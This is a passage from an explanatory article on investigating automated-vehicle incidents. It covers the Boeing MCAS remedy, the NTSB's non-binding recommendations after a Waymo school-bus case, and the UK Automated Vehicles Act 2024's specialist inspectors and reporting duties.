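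The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and let it return in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. The remedy also required Boeing to provide simulator training for pilots. An aircraft full of passengers and an empty robotaxi beside a school bus pose very different risks, but the interim decision has the same form in both cases. Anyone who relies on people to catch a system's errors while it stays in service should first test those people on the actual fault, with all the distractions it brings.

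### Investigators from outside

Waymo's committees decide whether Waymo's fixes are good enough, and NHTSA can challenge them, but the NTSB is the body whose main job is to draw lessons for everyone else. Koopman argues that the chief benefit of its school-bus investigation is that other companies could learn from findings Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

The NTSB's recommendations aren't binding, however. Koopman lists several on automated vehicles, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. Two of them came out of the Tempe crash. Even an excellent investigation can therefore fail to change a system if the recipient of a recommendation doesn't act.

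The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors, modelled on the branches that investigate air, rail and marine accidents. Their purpose is to identify and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, and explicitly not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence, which should include a remote desk's logs. The regulator handles sanctions separately, and can fine a company or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. This separation should make assistants and engineers more willing to explain their mistakes, though they may still worry about what their employer will do.

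The Act also allows ministers to require police forces and local authorities to report incidents. If Texas had imposed such a duty, Austin's bus-camera footage could have reached the regulator routinely, without a television report in another state.

Most of this is not yet in place, because the government is bringing the Act into effect in stages. In December 2025 it was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, and it planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. The inspectors' work depends on the main scheme, under which the government authorises vehicles to drive themselves, so Britain has no investigation yet to compare with the one in Austin.
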